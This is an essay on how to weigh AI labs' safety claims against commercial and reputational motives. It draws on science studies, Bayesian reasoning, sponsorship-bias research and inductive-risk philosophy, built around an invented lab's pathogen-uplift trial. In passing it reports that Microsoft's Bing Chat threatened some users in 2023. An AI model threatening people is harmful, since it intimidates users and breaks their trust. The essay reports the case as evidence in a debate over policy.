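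Doubt can favour either side of a safety dispute, depending on the lab's release rule. Suppose a sociologist shows that both the announcement and the testers' warning depended on judgement calls. Her finding is a reason to wait under a cautious rule, but it allows release under a permissive one. She can't choose the rule, but she can find out what it is before she publishes and state what her finding implies about each claim.

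### The third wave and its critics

In 2002, Collins and his colleague Robert Evans proposed a third wave of science studies, in which sociologists would help work out whose opinion should count on a technical question. In their account, sociologists in the first wave took scientists' authority for granted, and those in the second, which included SSK, showed how far science is a social activity. But the second wave made it hard to say why an expert's opinion should count for more than anyone else's. Collins and Evans wanted to treat expertise as something people really have, with or without qualifications. Their examples included the sheep farmers of Cumbria, whom Brian Wynne had studied after fallout from Chernobyl reached their hills. The farmers knew things about grazing that the government's scientists needed but didn't ask about.

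They also described interactional expertise, which is fluency in a field without the ability to practise it. People acquire it by talking with practitioners for a long time. After decades among gravitational-wave physicists, Collins can follow their arguments about a detector, though he couldn't build one.

This partly solves the problem Collins had raised against Bricmont, that a sociologist would have to be a better physicist than the people she studies. With interactional expertise in model testing, she could see why the change of version mattered and which objections a specialist would take seriously, though she still couldn't measure how much the two versions differed. And if she learned the language of model testing only from people at the lab, she too might come to see a trial of sixty people as large.

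Wynne and Sheila Jasanoff, another leading STS scholar, published objections in 2003. Jasanoff argued that institutions and political cultures determine who counts as an expert, so sociologists can't sort people into experts and non-experts beforehand. She added that the public takes part in technical decisions to hold power to account, not only because some citizens have useful knowledge. Wynne objected that Collins and Evans took for granted what a public dispute is about. Experts usually decide this, and the public may be challenging their decision.

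These objections are strongest against the invented lab's threshold, which was whether its model doubled the volunteers' score. A resident of a nearby city might ask why a company may add to the risk of an epidemic at all, and expertise in testing doesn't entitle the lab to dismiss that question. But a statistician's answer should count for more than the resident's or the chief executive's on whether a trial with thirty people in each group can distinguish a 1.6-fold increase from a doubling.

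### Did science studies help to create post-truth politics?

The argument resumed in 2017, after Donald Trump's first election. Sergio Sismondo, who edited the journal *Social Studies of Science*, denied that STS was to blame for a "post-truth" politics in which evidence no longer seemed to matter. Collins, Evans and Martin Weinel replied that the field, in treating experts and everyone else as equals, shared the logic of the populists' attack on experts. In responses quoted in *Virtual diversity revisited* (Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo, 2025), Sismondo was "hard-pressed to see much in common" between STS and post-truth, and Michael Lynch, another STS scholar, called it "the height of hubris" to hold the field responsible for the rhetoric behind manufactured controversies.

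History supports Michael Lynch, since tobacco companies were manufacturing doubt about cancer research in the 1950s, some twenty years before Bloor's book. But this doesn't answer the complaint about logic, because STS researchers still need some way to tell manufactured doubt from reasonable doubt, even if no politician has ever read their work.

Collins and colleagues use the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine as a cautionary example. Some parents in the 1990s believed that the vaccine had caused their children's autism, but epidemiologists detected no increase in autism in countries that had adopted it. Collins and colleagues accuse other STS scholars, "led by" Jasanoff and Wynne, of supporting the parents and never retracting that support. They offer little evidence for this. According to Evans's notes from a 2008 workshop, Wynne said that parents who worried about the vaccine were asking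 "relevant questions" that others were dismissing unreasonably, but someone can think that and also think the vaccine is safe. They quote Jasanoff only from a later talk, which was about the political authority of expert institutions.

The example does show a drawback of keeping quiet. A sociologist who knows the epidemiology but reports only that officials were high-handed with parents leaves those parents less well informed than they could have been.

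The 2025 reply also offers researchers a better rule than silence. Collins and colleagues write that in science, "including a scientific STS, commitment must be cooled". A researcher may start with strong feelings as long as she uses procedures that could prove her wrong, such as blind tests and attempts to repeat a result. She should also state her opponents' position well enough to satisfy them. Under this rule, a sociologist who suspects the invented lab of cutting corners can say so if she has looked just as hard for signs that it didn't. She could ask someone to compare the two versions' answers without knowing which version gave which, and publish the result even if the answers are identical.

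### How critical AI studies has taken up the question

Researchers in critical AI studies, a young field that draws on STS and the humanities, are asking what makes their work critical. Schjøtt, Thylstrup and Ravn convened a panel on this question for 9 September 2026, at the conference of the European Association for the Study of Science and Technology (EASST). Their description takes up Latour's worry that critique may run out of steam, and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's warning that critics too often treat AI as a single, coherent thing. Suchman's warning is useful in a safety dispute because people can only test whether a particular version of a system, with particular safeguards, is safe, not whether AI in general is.

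One paper on the panel applies symmetry to American AI policy in 2025 by treating both AI and democracy as things that people construct. It is also openly political and considers how STS might help spread new democratic mechanisms. Another paper examines an industry coalition that sets standards for recording where digital content comes from. It argues that large technology companies use the standards to look responsible and head off regulation. This argument explains the companies' behaviour by their interests, and it could be true whether or not the standards work.

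The panel starts from Schjøtt and colleagues' call for critics to demystify the "enchanted stories" about AI's capabilities that industry hype encourages. Companies do exaggerate, but a warning that a model could help someone make a pathogen is also a story about its capabilities. A researcher who assumes such stories are hype has already sided against the testers who raise the warning. None of the panel's nine abstracts is about a lab's decision to release a model, where this assumption would do the most harm.

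### The critic's own interests

A grant can distort a sociologist's report, just as a contract can distort a lab's announcement. In their reply to Collins, Martin, Richards and Scott listed jobs, promotions, grants and status among the influences on a researcher's choice of method, and said these applied to themselves and Collins too. Martin later observed that most science-studies scholars he met were strongly committed to causes, methods and their own careers, but seldom admitted it in print. He suspected that if they were open about their commitments, their research would lose some of the status it gets from looking neutral.

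Steve Fuller, a sociologist at Warwick, went further in *Why Science Studies Has Never Been Critical of Science*. He explained actor-network theory, which Latour developed with Michel Callon, as a strategic adaptation to a French research world of clients and contracts. If Fuller is right, this helps explain why the theory suited its makers, but it doesn't tell us whether Latour was wrong that critics exempt whatever they love from criticism. We can test that claim by reading what critics have written.

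The same applies to the sociologist at the invented lab. Suppose a foundation that campaigns for slower AI development paid for her research, and her publisher wanted a scandal. She reports that the volunteers used an earlier version of the model and that each group had thirty people. Anyone with the trial's records can check both statements, and her funding doesn't affect whether they are true. She also says that the manager "seemed anxious to please the customer". Readers have to rely on her choice of interviews and her judgement of tone for that claim, so they have good reason to ask who paid her and what she left out. How much such a motive should count is a separate question, which applies equally to the lab.

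A social researcher should disclose her funding, her allegiances and any conditions the lab set for access. Access conditions are easy to overlook. CSIRO wanted to clear everything Scott wrote, and a researcher who needs a lab to let her back in next year has a reason to soften her criticism. Where confidentiality allows, she should also publish her interview questions and let someone with different sympathies review her transcripts.

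That reader will have interests too, but this doesn't make the checking pointless. People with different interests are unlikely to make all the same mistakes, and a biased reader can still find a misquotation. If the lab discovers that the foundation was hoping for a damning report, it has good reason to check every quotation in the report. The lab would still have to show that the version it tested behaved like the one it released.

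## When does a commercial or reputational motive weaken a safety claim?

A motive weakens a safety claim when people have to take the claim on trust and the motive might have led the speaker to make it even if it were false. The motive doesn't show that the claim is false.

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. Sokal (1997) gives an example from physics in *What the Social Text Affair Does and Does Not Prove*. The philosopher Sandra Harding had pointed out that American physicists studied quantum electronics in the 1940s and 1950s largely because of its possible military uses. Sokal, a physicist, agrees but replies that this history has no bearing on whether transistors obey the laws of quantum mechanics. Engineers can test a transistor regardless of who paid for the research.

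Readers of the invented lab's Monday announcement can't test any of its claims. If the lab publishes nothing else, the contract that fixed the launch date affects how far they can rely on the lab's word. If the lab later publishes the full records of its trial, the contract is relevant only to what the lab may have left out, such as an earlier trial with a worse result.

### Would the lab have said the same anyway?

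When we take a claim on trust, we should ask whether the speaker would have made it even if it were false. Sokal's hoax is an extreme case. In 1996, the cultural-studies journal *Social Text* published his parody of postmodern writing about physics as a serious article. According to Sokal, the editors admitted they couldn't understand the physics, asked nobody who could, and accepted the article because it came from an ally and flattered their views. If so, they would have accepted it whether or not it made sense, and their acceptance was no evidence of its quality.

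Most speakers with a motive to call a model safe are still more likely to do so when it is safe, so their claims carry some information. Suppose that half of a thousand models are below the danger threshold. A lab with a launch date to meet announces "below threshold" for 95% of the models that are below it and 60% of those that aren't, making 475 true announcements and 300 false ones. A reader who hears one of these announcements should raise the probability that the model is below the threshold from 0.50 to 475/775, or about 0.61.

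An outside tester also clears 95% of the models below the threshold, but only 10% of the others. The tester makes 475 true announcements and 50 false ones, so an announcement should raise the reader's probability that the model is below the threshold from 0.50 to 475/525, or about 0.90.

Let *p* be the probability the reader gives the claim before the announcement, *t* the chance of the announcement if the claim is true, and *f* the chance if it is false. After the announcement, her probability is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table applies this formula to four speakers, with *p* = 0.5 for each.

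| Who announces "below threshold" | Chance of saying so if true | Chance of saying so if false | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab that would say so regardless | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| The lab with a launch date | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| A lab that expects outsiders to check | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| The outside tester | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A motive to reassure can make the lab's word worthless as evidence, as in the top row, but that leaves the reader's probability at 0.50. For the announcement to lower it, the lab would have to be more likely to make the announcement when the claim was false than when it was true. That could happen for reasons other than the motive. For example, if labs with sound trials nearly always publish their records, a bare announcement suggests that this lab doesn't have a sound trial. The evidence against the claim is then the missing records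 rather than the contract.

The motive also makes an admission more convincing. The lab with a launch date doesn't announce "below threshold" for only 25 of the 500 models that are below it, but for 200 of the 500 that aren't. If the lab stays silent about a model, the reader should lower their probability that it is below the threshold to 25/225, or 0.11.

The sociologist's discovery of the contract can therefore change what a reader ought to believe. Suppose the reader had assumed that the lab would clear a dangerous model only 20% of the time, but after learning of the contract thinks the figure is closer to 60%. His probability that the model is safe should drop from 0.83 to 0.61, although he has learned nothing new about the model's abilities in biology.

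A reputational motive can make a lab's safety claim less reliable or more reliable, depending on whether outsiders will check it. A lab that wants to look careful has a reason to hide a bad result if nobody will ever find it, but a reason to report it if outsiders will test the model next month. The outside test is still stronger evidence than the lab's claim. If the lab and the tester make their mistakes independently, reports of "below threshold" from both raise the reader's probability that the model is below the threshold to 0.94, compared with 0.90 from the tester's report alone. If the tester relied on the lab's data, the lab's report adds even less.

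These figures are invented, and nobody can work out a false-clear rate from a contract. The best guide to that rate would be how often the lab's earlier claims held up in outside testing. Without that record, a reader can at least ask how much similar motives have distorted research elsewhere.

### Must the critic find the flaw first?

Sokal doesn't object to critics having political commitments, and he praises antiracist critiques of eugenics. But he thinks critics should first show by ordinary scientific argument that the research is flawed, and "then, and only then" explain how the researchers' prejudices led them astray. At the invented lab, the critic would first show that the trial was too small to tell 1.6 from 2, and then mention the contract.

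If critics check whether a safety claim is wrong before they look for a commercial or reputational motive, they avoid explaining an error that doesn't exist. Bloor would object that this approach reserves social explanation for bad science, but Sokal also wants to know which social conditions help good science.

Sokal thinks sociologists who can't assess the evidence should stay out of a scientific controversy unless they can rely on an independent scientific community that has assessed it. People studying this year's AI models can't draw on what scientists learn later, as historians can. Outside biologists and statisticians could assess the invented lab's trial if they had the records. If the lab keeps the records private, nobody outside can complete Sokal's first step, and a rule against discussing motives until then would let the lab avoid that discussion by withholding its evidence.

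A critic who can't get the evidence may start with the motive, as long as she limits her conclusion. She can say that the announcement gives readers little reason to believe the model is below the threshold, but not that the trial was unsound or that the model is dangerous. She may also use the motive to decide what to check. The manager's refusal to allow a fortnight, for example, gives her a reason to compare the two versions of the model, but she has to make that comparison before she calls the trial flawed.

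Another limitation of Sokal's order is that bias may be visible only across many studies. A critic could examine each study separately, find nothing wrong with it, and miss a pattern that appears when she sorts the studies by who paid for them.

### Sponsored research in medicine

Medical researchers have looked for a link between industry sponsorship and study results in thousands of trials. In 2017, Lundh and colleagues pooled evidence from 75 papers in the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. Each paper compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other funding.

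Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report favourable results on whether the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of 100 sponsored studies did. That is a reason to discount a sponsored result, but hardly a reason to ignore it. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate in quality for the ratio on results and low for the ratio on conclusions.

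They also checked for the flaws that medical reviewers usually look for. Sponsored studies were no worse at assigning patients to treatments at random, following them up or reporting all the planned outcomes, and they were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). A critic applying the standard checklist to one study at a time would often have found nothing to report. But comparing groups of studies is also an ordinary scientific argument, so it extends Sokal's first step rather than breaking his rule.

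A study can pass these checks and still favour its sponsor. Sismondo, the STS scholar who denied that his field had helped to create post-truth politics, explains how in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021). He points out that drug companies and their contractors design, analyse and write up most sponsored trials themselves. They can choose a convenient dose, patients likely to respond, or a weak comparison treatment, and then run the trial impeccably. They can also publish only the trials that went well.

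Sismondo concludes that industry funding biases results, because he sees no reason why other funding should bias them in any consistent direction. Companies may pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work, which could explain some of the favourable results. But it wouldn't explain another of Cochrane's findings, that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with the studies' own results less often than those of other studies did (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers).

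The evidence is weakest for findings about harms, which are the closest parallel to AI safety claims. Only four papers compared how often sponsored and independent studies reported favourable results on harms. The pooled ratio was 1.37, but the confidence interval was 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsorship might have made such results much more common or somewhat rarer.

The effect also varies between fields. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of sponsorship in surgery, five of which detected an association with positive results. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, describes an analysis that found a starker contrast in studies of milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. Manufacturers were the sole funders of 16 studies that tested the effect of a drink, and none had an unfavourable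 result, whereas seven of the other 19 did. Because the effect varies this much, nobody can apply the ratio of 1.27 from drug research to an AI lab.

### Industry influence on AI research

Companies are involved in a great deal of AI research. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. At least one author had a company affiliation in 27.65% of the papers, and in more than a third of those from 2024. They count every such affiliation as a conflict of interest, but by their definition someone can have a conflict without acting on it. They didn't test whether the papers' results favoured the companies.

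The evidence of biased results comes mostly from research on social media. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares the standards of proof in different studies of Meta's platforms. When Meta's researchers measured benefits to users' well-being, they counted an effect as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 10% of the time. A later study of the 2020 American election, by Meta and academic researchers, recorded a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who stopped using the platform. Chance alone would produce an effect at least that large 1.5% of the time. This figure rose to 7.6% after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, and they reported no significant effect. The effect would have counted as significant under the 10% threshold used for benefits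 to well-being.

Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, and the two studies had different teams. The comparison shows how a choice of standard can favour a company, but it doesn't show that anyone made the choice for that reason. Bak-Coleman and colleagues stress that nobody needs to be dishonest for a company to benefit. Scientists use different methods, and a company can fund those whose methods already tend to produce results it welcomes, without interfering in their work.

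This complicates the question of what a speaker would have said if the claim were false. Each of these scientists may sincerely report what her data show, but a reader who sees only the work that the company chose to fund and publish would see much the same picture if the product were harmful. So the reader should ask the question about the whole process that produced the claim, including who was chosen to do the work and which results stayed private. At the invented lab, the testers might be entirely honest and the announcement still unreliable, because an executive picked the team that used the easiest test.

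A company can also avoid bad news by choosing what to study. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes research projects sponsored by the food industry, of which 40% were about lack of exercise and 10% about highly processed food. It also reports that most of the industry-funded drug trials in a 2006 overview compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, a different dose of the same drug or another of the sponsor's drugs. The result of such a trial can be correct, but a patient can't learn from it whether a competitor's drug is better.

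Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for a similar gap in AI. They searched the titles and abstracts of generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities for keywords on risks that arise when people use a system, such as misinformation, persuasion, and errors in medicine or finance. These topics appeared in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. By this measure, the universities neglected the topics almost as much as the companies, which Strauss and colleagues accuse of severe neglect. The share of papers on hallucinations and other inaccuracies was about twice as high for the companies as for the universities. The search also left out system cards, where labs report many of their tests.

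Strauss and colleagues blame the gap on commercial incentives and on a philosophy that puts the risk of human extinction first. Counting papers can't distinguish between these causes, and someone who studies extinction because she thinks it matters most is making a value judgement, even if her employer benefits. A biased choice of topic also doesn't make the answers wrong. The invented lab's biology trial could be sound even if the lab chose to test biology because it expected a good result.

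Citation patterns are even weaker evidence, because they don't show whether a paper's findings are true. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences up to 2022. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers 2% more than average, which the study describes as insularity. But this tendency to cite similarly funded work was even stronger among publicly funded papers and among unfunded ones. Industry-funded papers also attracted many more citations, perhaps partly because companies release software that other researchers use and cite.

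### Are warnings of catastrophe a sales pitch?

The examples so far assume that companies gain from reassurance. Some critics think AI companies gain from alarm.

The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues that AI companies' warnings also serve to attract investors. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay warning that AI could bring mass destruction and political tyranny. Seventeen days later, the company raised $30 billion. On this reading, investors were meant to conclude that the technology is the most important in history and that Anthropic is the responsible company to build it.

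The timing doesn't help us decide whether Amodei meant what he wrote, because a company that raises money as often as Anthropic will publish many of its essays close to a funding round anyway. The article makes a better argument when it compares his words with his conduct. It says his proposals, such as transparency laws and progressive taxation, are too modest for someone who really thinks civilisation may be in danger within a year or two. But it also says that no company could stop even if it wanted to, because its employees would join competitors and China would carry on. Someone who believed that could be sincerely frightened and still propose modest remedies.

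Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, focuses on regulators rather than investors. In early 2023, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that AI was already causing. He argues that by talking about the end of civilisation, executives made these harms look small and themselves look indispensable. He notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models that March, but that none of them observed it. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the industry's language about extinction, and she later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. These events are consistent with either a strategy or a sincere warning that impressed politicians. Kayser-Bril has no direct evidence of what the executives intended, and he thinks a secret agreement is unlikely.

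He also observes that tobacco companies cast doubt on the harm their products did, and that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. If companies usually lose by calling their own products dangerous, an AI company that does so is more believable. The critics' best answer is that, unlike a warning about lung cancer, a warning that a product could end civilisation is also a boast about its power.

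Not every technology company took up the boast. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook answered "more hysterical". Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in every area. Both companies had AI to sell, so alarm can't be the obvious sales technique for the whole industry. Alarm might still suit a young lab that needs capital and a reputation for responsibility more than it suits an established company with other products.

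Interests can lie behind both reassurance and alarm, so finding an interest doesn't settle which to believe. Suppose the invented lab's chief executive warns that the company's next model could help to start an epidemic. If she would issue this warning with probability 0.90 when the model was dangerous and 0.70 when it wasn't, a reader who started at even odds should raise the probability of danger only to 0.56. The reader needs evidence about how likely she would be to issue the warning if the model weren't dangerous.

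Some of that evidence would be in the company's private records. If the chief executive is sincere, her messages to colleagues should express the same worry as her speeches, and she should tell customers about it as well as investors. Her conduct is stronger evidence when it goes against her own interests, such as delaying a profitable launch or supporting a law that binds her company this year instead of all companies at some later date. Opposing a particular law would prove less about her sincerity, because she might think it badly written. She could also publish the test behind the warning so that outsiders can repeat it. Her sincerity would then matter much less, because her motives don't determine whether she is right about the model.

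Defenders of the companies often reply that these worries are older than the companies. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that could design better machines, and about the problem of keeping them under control. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By late 2023, when OpenAI had a very successful product, he was saying he didn't think everyone would go extinct. He may have changed his mind, or found that alarm no longer suited the business.

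The earlier warnings from Good and Altman refute the idea that AI companies invented the danger to sell their products. Good's warning is stronger evidence than Altman's, because Good had no AI company to promote and Altman was about to start one. Neither warning refutes Kayser-Bril's narrower claim that executives found an existing fear useful in 2023, and the age of a worry doesn't show that it is correct.

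Some founders may have started their companies because they were afraid of AI, and now profit from a reputation for taking the danger seriously. Both their beliefs and their interests then give them reason to warn about AI, so an interviewer will struggle to tell which motive led to a given warning. She would learn more from a case where the two conflict. For example, if a lab known for its warnings finds that its new model is less dangerous than it predicted, she can see whether it publishes that result as prominently as the warning.

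## How do legitimate value judgements differ from commercial distortion?

Values can legitimately help a lab decide how much evidence it needs before releasing a model, but they can't replace that evidence. A commercial interest distorts the decision when the lab believes something because it is profitable to believe, or when it counts all of its own potential losses but ignores most of other people's.

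### Why evidence alone can't settle a release

No trial can make us certain that a model is safe, so somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this decision is partly ethical. We want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound, because a mistake about the buckles would do much less harm. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever thought about the problem that way.

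Carl Hempel called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". A lab can make two such mistakes, clearing a dangerous model or holding back a safe one. For a trial of a given size and design, making one mistake less likely usually makes the other more likely. A larger trial can make both less likely, but it requires more resources.

One objection is that scientists can report the probability of danger and let others decide what to do. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. This answer isn't decisive. The philosopher Gregor Betz thinks scientists can qualify their statements until they are beyond reasonable doubt, as Ohnesorge (2020) recounts in *The Limits of Conventional Justification*. The range of 1.1 to 2.3 from the invented lab's trial was such a statement, and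 both the cautious and the permissive assessor accepted it.

The philosopher Heather Douglas gave a better answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), arguing that scientists take risks long before they have a result to qualify. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin, a pollutant. Pathologists have examined the same slides of rat liver at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. The paper industry requested the third review, in 1990, in which seven pathologists settled disagreements by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its dioxin rules. Pathologists risk exposing the public to a poison if they call every borderline growth harmless, and burdening industry needlessly if they call them all cancerous.

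Blinding the pathologists to which rats received dioxin would help, and Douglas recommends blinding where it works. But the higher doses visibly damaged the liver, so the pathologists could tell which slides came from heavily dosed rats. The biologists who marked the volunteers' plans at the invented lab might have had the same problem if the model's phrasing was easy to recognise. The lab could publish its rule for borderline plans and show how the ratio changes under a different rule.

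The lab still has to launch the model, restrict it or wait, however carefully it qualifies its findings, and the findings alone can't determine which it should do.

### Whose costs count?

Suppose that delaying a release would cause a loss of 5 units, an accident would cause a loss of 1,000, and the delay would prevent the accident. If the probability of an accident after an immediate release is *p*, the expected loss from releasing now is 1,000*p*, which is less than the loss from delay only if *p* is below 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

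Now suppose the company would bear only 5% of the accident's cost, through compensation and lost business, but the full cost of delay. An accident would cost it 50 units, so it gains by releasing whenever *p* is below 5/50, or 10%. The table also includes a company that the law makes liable for most of the damage.

| Whose costs count | Cost of delay | Cost of an accident | Release if the probability is below | Decision at 1% |
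|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% | Wait |
| A company that bears 5% of the accident's cost | 5 | 50 | 10% | Release |
| A company that bears 80% of the accident's cost | 5 | 800 | 0.625% | Wait |

If everyone agreed that the probability of an accident was 1%, the company, which would bear 5% of the losses, would release the model, while someone counting everyone's losses would hold it back. They agree about the evidence. The company's decision does respond to evidence, since it would also hold the model back if the probability rose to 12%. But its decision responds far too little to the interests of those at risk, and an investigator who examined only the trial would miss this distortion.

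The calculation simplifies the decision by putting deaths and lost sales on one scale, assuming that everyone accepts the same probability of an accident, and treating a small chance of a catastrophe as no worse than a certain loss of the same expected size. It also ignores restricted releases and assumes that a delay would prevent the accident. If a delay only halved the probability, the limits in the first two rows would double, to 1% and 20%.

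The most important assumption is that only the company loses from a delay. If the model would help doctors, their patients might lose another 200 units from a delay. Counting everyone's losses, release would be worthwhile up to a probability of 20.5%, but the company's own limit would still be 10%. At 15%, the company would hold back a model that people would be better off having. So commercial interests can also make a company too cautious.

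### Moving the threshold after the result

Suppose the invented lab tests its next model in a much larger trial, which leaves little doubt that volunteers with the model score about 2.4 times as high as those without it. The lab's danger threshold is still 2. A week later, the lab raises the threshold to 3 and announces that the model is below it.

Bennett Holman and Torsten Wilholt named the general difficulty in *The new demarcation problem* (2022). The older demarcation problem was to distinguish science from pseudoscience. Most philosophers who study the question now accept that values have a necessary role in science, so the new problem is to distinguish their legitimate influences from their illegitimate ones. Holman and Wilholt proposed conditions that a solution should meet and tried them on a case where the influence of conflicting values was hard to judge. The raised threshold is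 also hard to judge, because labs can have good reasons to revise a threshold.

Douglas's own solution depends on the role a value plays. In a direct role, a value is itself a reason for a choice, as when researchers refuse to experiment on people without their consent. In an indirect role, it helps them decide how much uncertainty to accept. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, a review of Douglas's 2009 book of the same name, Fagan explains that Douglas allows both roles early in research, when scientists choose their problems, but only the indirect role when they decide which hypothesis to accept. Otherwise, scientists could accept a hypothesis because they wanted it to be true.

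By this test, the lab may not treat its wish to launch as a reason to conclude that a ratio of 2.4 is harmless. It may raise the threshold if new experiments show that volunteers with scores that high still can't make a pathogen, since evidence would then justify the change. If the lab instead says openly that it has reconsidered the harm done by false alarms and now accepts more risk, it is weighing the consequences of error, as Douglas asks scientists to do. But we can't tell from her distinction whether the lab has given enough weight to the people who might die.

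This gap worried Wilholt. Industry-funded researchers had repeatedly tested bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics that acts like oestrogen, on a strain of rat known to be insensitive to oestrogen. They could have defended this choice by saying that a false alarm would deprive people of useful plastics. In *Values, Bias and Replicability*, Sikorski (2024) concludes that philosophers should go back to excluding moral and political values from the justification of hypotheses, because anyone who allows them must also accept some of the bias that funders introduce.

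Sikorski's conclusion doesn't follow if we separate the decision to accept a chemical from the claim that it is safe. A company could argue that bisphenol A is so useful that people should accept it without good evidence of its safety. That is a value judgement, which others can dispute. But rats that don't respond to oestrogen would probably have stayed healthy even if the chemical harmed people by mimicking oestrogen. Their health therefore doesn't support the claim that it is safe in that respect, however much people value plastics.

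Wilholt (2009) proposed a different solution in *Bias and values in scientific research*. Researchers have to rely on one another's results, so they need shared conventions about which risks of error to take, even if no particular balance is uniquely rational. Wilholt defines bias, in a passage Ohnesorge quotes, as breaching such a convention "in order to increase the likelihood of arriving at a preferred result". A critic can therefore identify bias without working out the correct threshold.

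The lab may have broken a convention of risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual order of work, in which an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable at the planning stage and later judges the risk against these "pre-established criteria". A lab that changes its criteria to get a model through would be biased by Wilholt's definition. But the lab might have changed them for another reason. Risk managers expect to revise their work as they learn, and an honest lab may not notice that a threshold is badly chosen until a model crosses it. The critic could ask whether the lab has ever lowered a threshold on evidence of similar strength. The lab could help by also reporting the result against the old threshold and using the new one only for later models.

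Wilholt's test fails if the convention itself is bad. Ohnesorge gives the example of early drug trials, in which companies check whether a new compound is safe enough for further testing. Companies leave an estimated 95% of these results unpublished, which breaks no convention but hides evidence of harm. Publishing everything would make harms easier to detect without making benefits harder to detect, so Ohnesorge thinks we can criticise this convention for working badly, without weighing missed harms against missed benefits. Similarly, if every lab raised its threshold whenever a model crossed it, no lab would be breaking a convention, but the thresholds would never stop a dangerous model.

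These tests leave out whether the people exposed to the extra risk had any say in it. *Concerns about Contextual Values in Science and the Legitimate/Illegitimate Distinction* (de Melo-Martin, 2024) treats distorting knowledge and imposing values on others as separate reasons for distinguishing legitimate influences from illegitimate ones. If the lab publishes the 2.4, the old threshold and the new one, it distorts nobody's knowledge of the model, but it may still be imposing its own tolerance for risk on everyone who could catch the disease.

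### Who may set the burden of proof?

The threshold calculation requires a probability, and often nobody has a reliable one. A lab relying only on its past record would need about 600 comparable releases without an accident to show with 95% confidence that the risk was below 0.5% per release. A critic relying on the same record to show that the risk was above 0.5% would need it to include accidents. So when evidence is scarce, the side with the burden of proof usually loses.

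Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object to putting this burden on those who want regulation. They argue that the available evidence is biased towards inaction, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also study the harms that are easiest to measure, and there is no record of kinds of accident that have not yet happened.

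Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, which govern how developers work. Their examples include registering the largest models with the government, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. California's law on safety frameworks, Senate Bill 53, is mostly a process rule. The governor had vetoed an earlier, more demanding bill, saying that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

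The best argument for requiring evidence before restriction is that mistaken restrictions also hurt people, and that this harm is hard to see. A patient whom a delayed model would have helped will probably never know it. If an imagined disaster were enough to justify a ban, regulators could ban almost anything. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that nobody can calibrate estimates of unprecedented AI risks because there are no past data. On that view, the 1% in the calculation above could be little more than a guess. Casper and colleagues also quote an article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, which requires a "high evidentiary standard" only for the risks that motivate "highly committal policy".

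This is a strong argument against an outright ban, but a much weaker one against a duty to report test results, because someone who wants regulators to wait for evidence has little reason to object to rules that would produce it. Process rules still have drawbacks. If a lab can't release a model until an outside assessor has finished, the rule causes a delay that leaves somebody worse off.

Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 authors had company affiliations that the article didn't disclose. The authors should have disclosed them, but readers can judge the argument about committal policies for themselves.

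The company that bears 5% of the losses from an accident would accept a risk twenty times higher than someone who counted everyone's losses would, so it shouldn't set the burden of proof alone. A legislature or regulator has a better claim to set it because it answers to many of the people at risk. However, it may neglect foreigners, who would also be at risk in an epidemic. Whoever sets the burden should do so before seeing the results.

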